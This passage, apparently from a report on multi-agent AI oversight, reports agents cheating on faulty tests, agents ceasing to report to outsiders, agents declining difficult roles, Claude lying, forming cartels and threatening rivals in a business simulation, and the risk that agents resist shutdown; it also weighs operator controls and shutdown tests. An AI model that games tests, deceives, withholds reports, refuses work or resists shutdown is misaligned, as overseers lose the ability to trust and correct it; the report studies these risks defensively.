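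Agents also need a way to warn each other and the operator. In Vaid's experiments, warnings worked best when they came early and appeared as messages. In teams of six with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning in the chat, and 2 did after two warnings. A note in the shared record barely helped. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the system had labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

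The operator should be able to pause the proposed loss of a role or resource as soon as any agent objects. Someone has to judge these objections, and false alarms will delay useful work. If ten teams each raise three objections a day and each objection takes ten minutes to check, a person will spend five hours a day checking them. Some agents may also decline roles merely because they are difficult, so the operator should compare how often each agent declines with how often its reasons hold up.

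Agents do not always use the commands they are given. All of Vaid's agents could stop and report the faulty test, but many cheated. Zarov and colleagues found that agents stopped reporting to outsiders during training on a shared reward.

### The risk that agents will refuse shutdown

Teaching agents to resist recruiters may lead them to protect their runs from the operator as well as from peers. Anderson warns that pressure to withstand exploitation by other agents may tie an agent more closely to its current goal and make the agent harder to correct.

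He gives an example from Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. These behaviors disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. But Anthropic also removed some business training, so the case does not show which was responsible. None of the behaviors involved refusing a shutdown.

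The agents could also become worse teammates. The scope limit in the repository experiment had this effect. Owners finished all their own tasks, while the agents that depended on them finished none. An agent that refuses every peer request would also refuse harmless ones, such as sharing notes after submitting its own work.

An operator can reduce both risks by training agents to consider who has authority over a loss, rather than to value their own runs more highly. The training examples should include approved losses that the agent accepts and unapproved losses that it refuses. A rule in the prompt is easier to reverse than training, and the operator can limit it to irreversible losses.

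Every test of refusal should also include an authorised shutdown and a request for approved help. The operator should stop one member of a working team and check whether the others resume its task. If 5% of agents refuse to shut down, 92 runs will reveal at least one refusal more than 99% of the time. But if the rate is 0.5%, the same number of runs will reveal none 63% of the time. Because rare refusals are hard to find, the software should be able to close any session without the agent's agreement.
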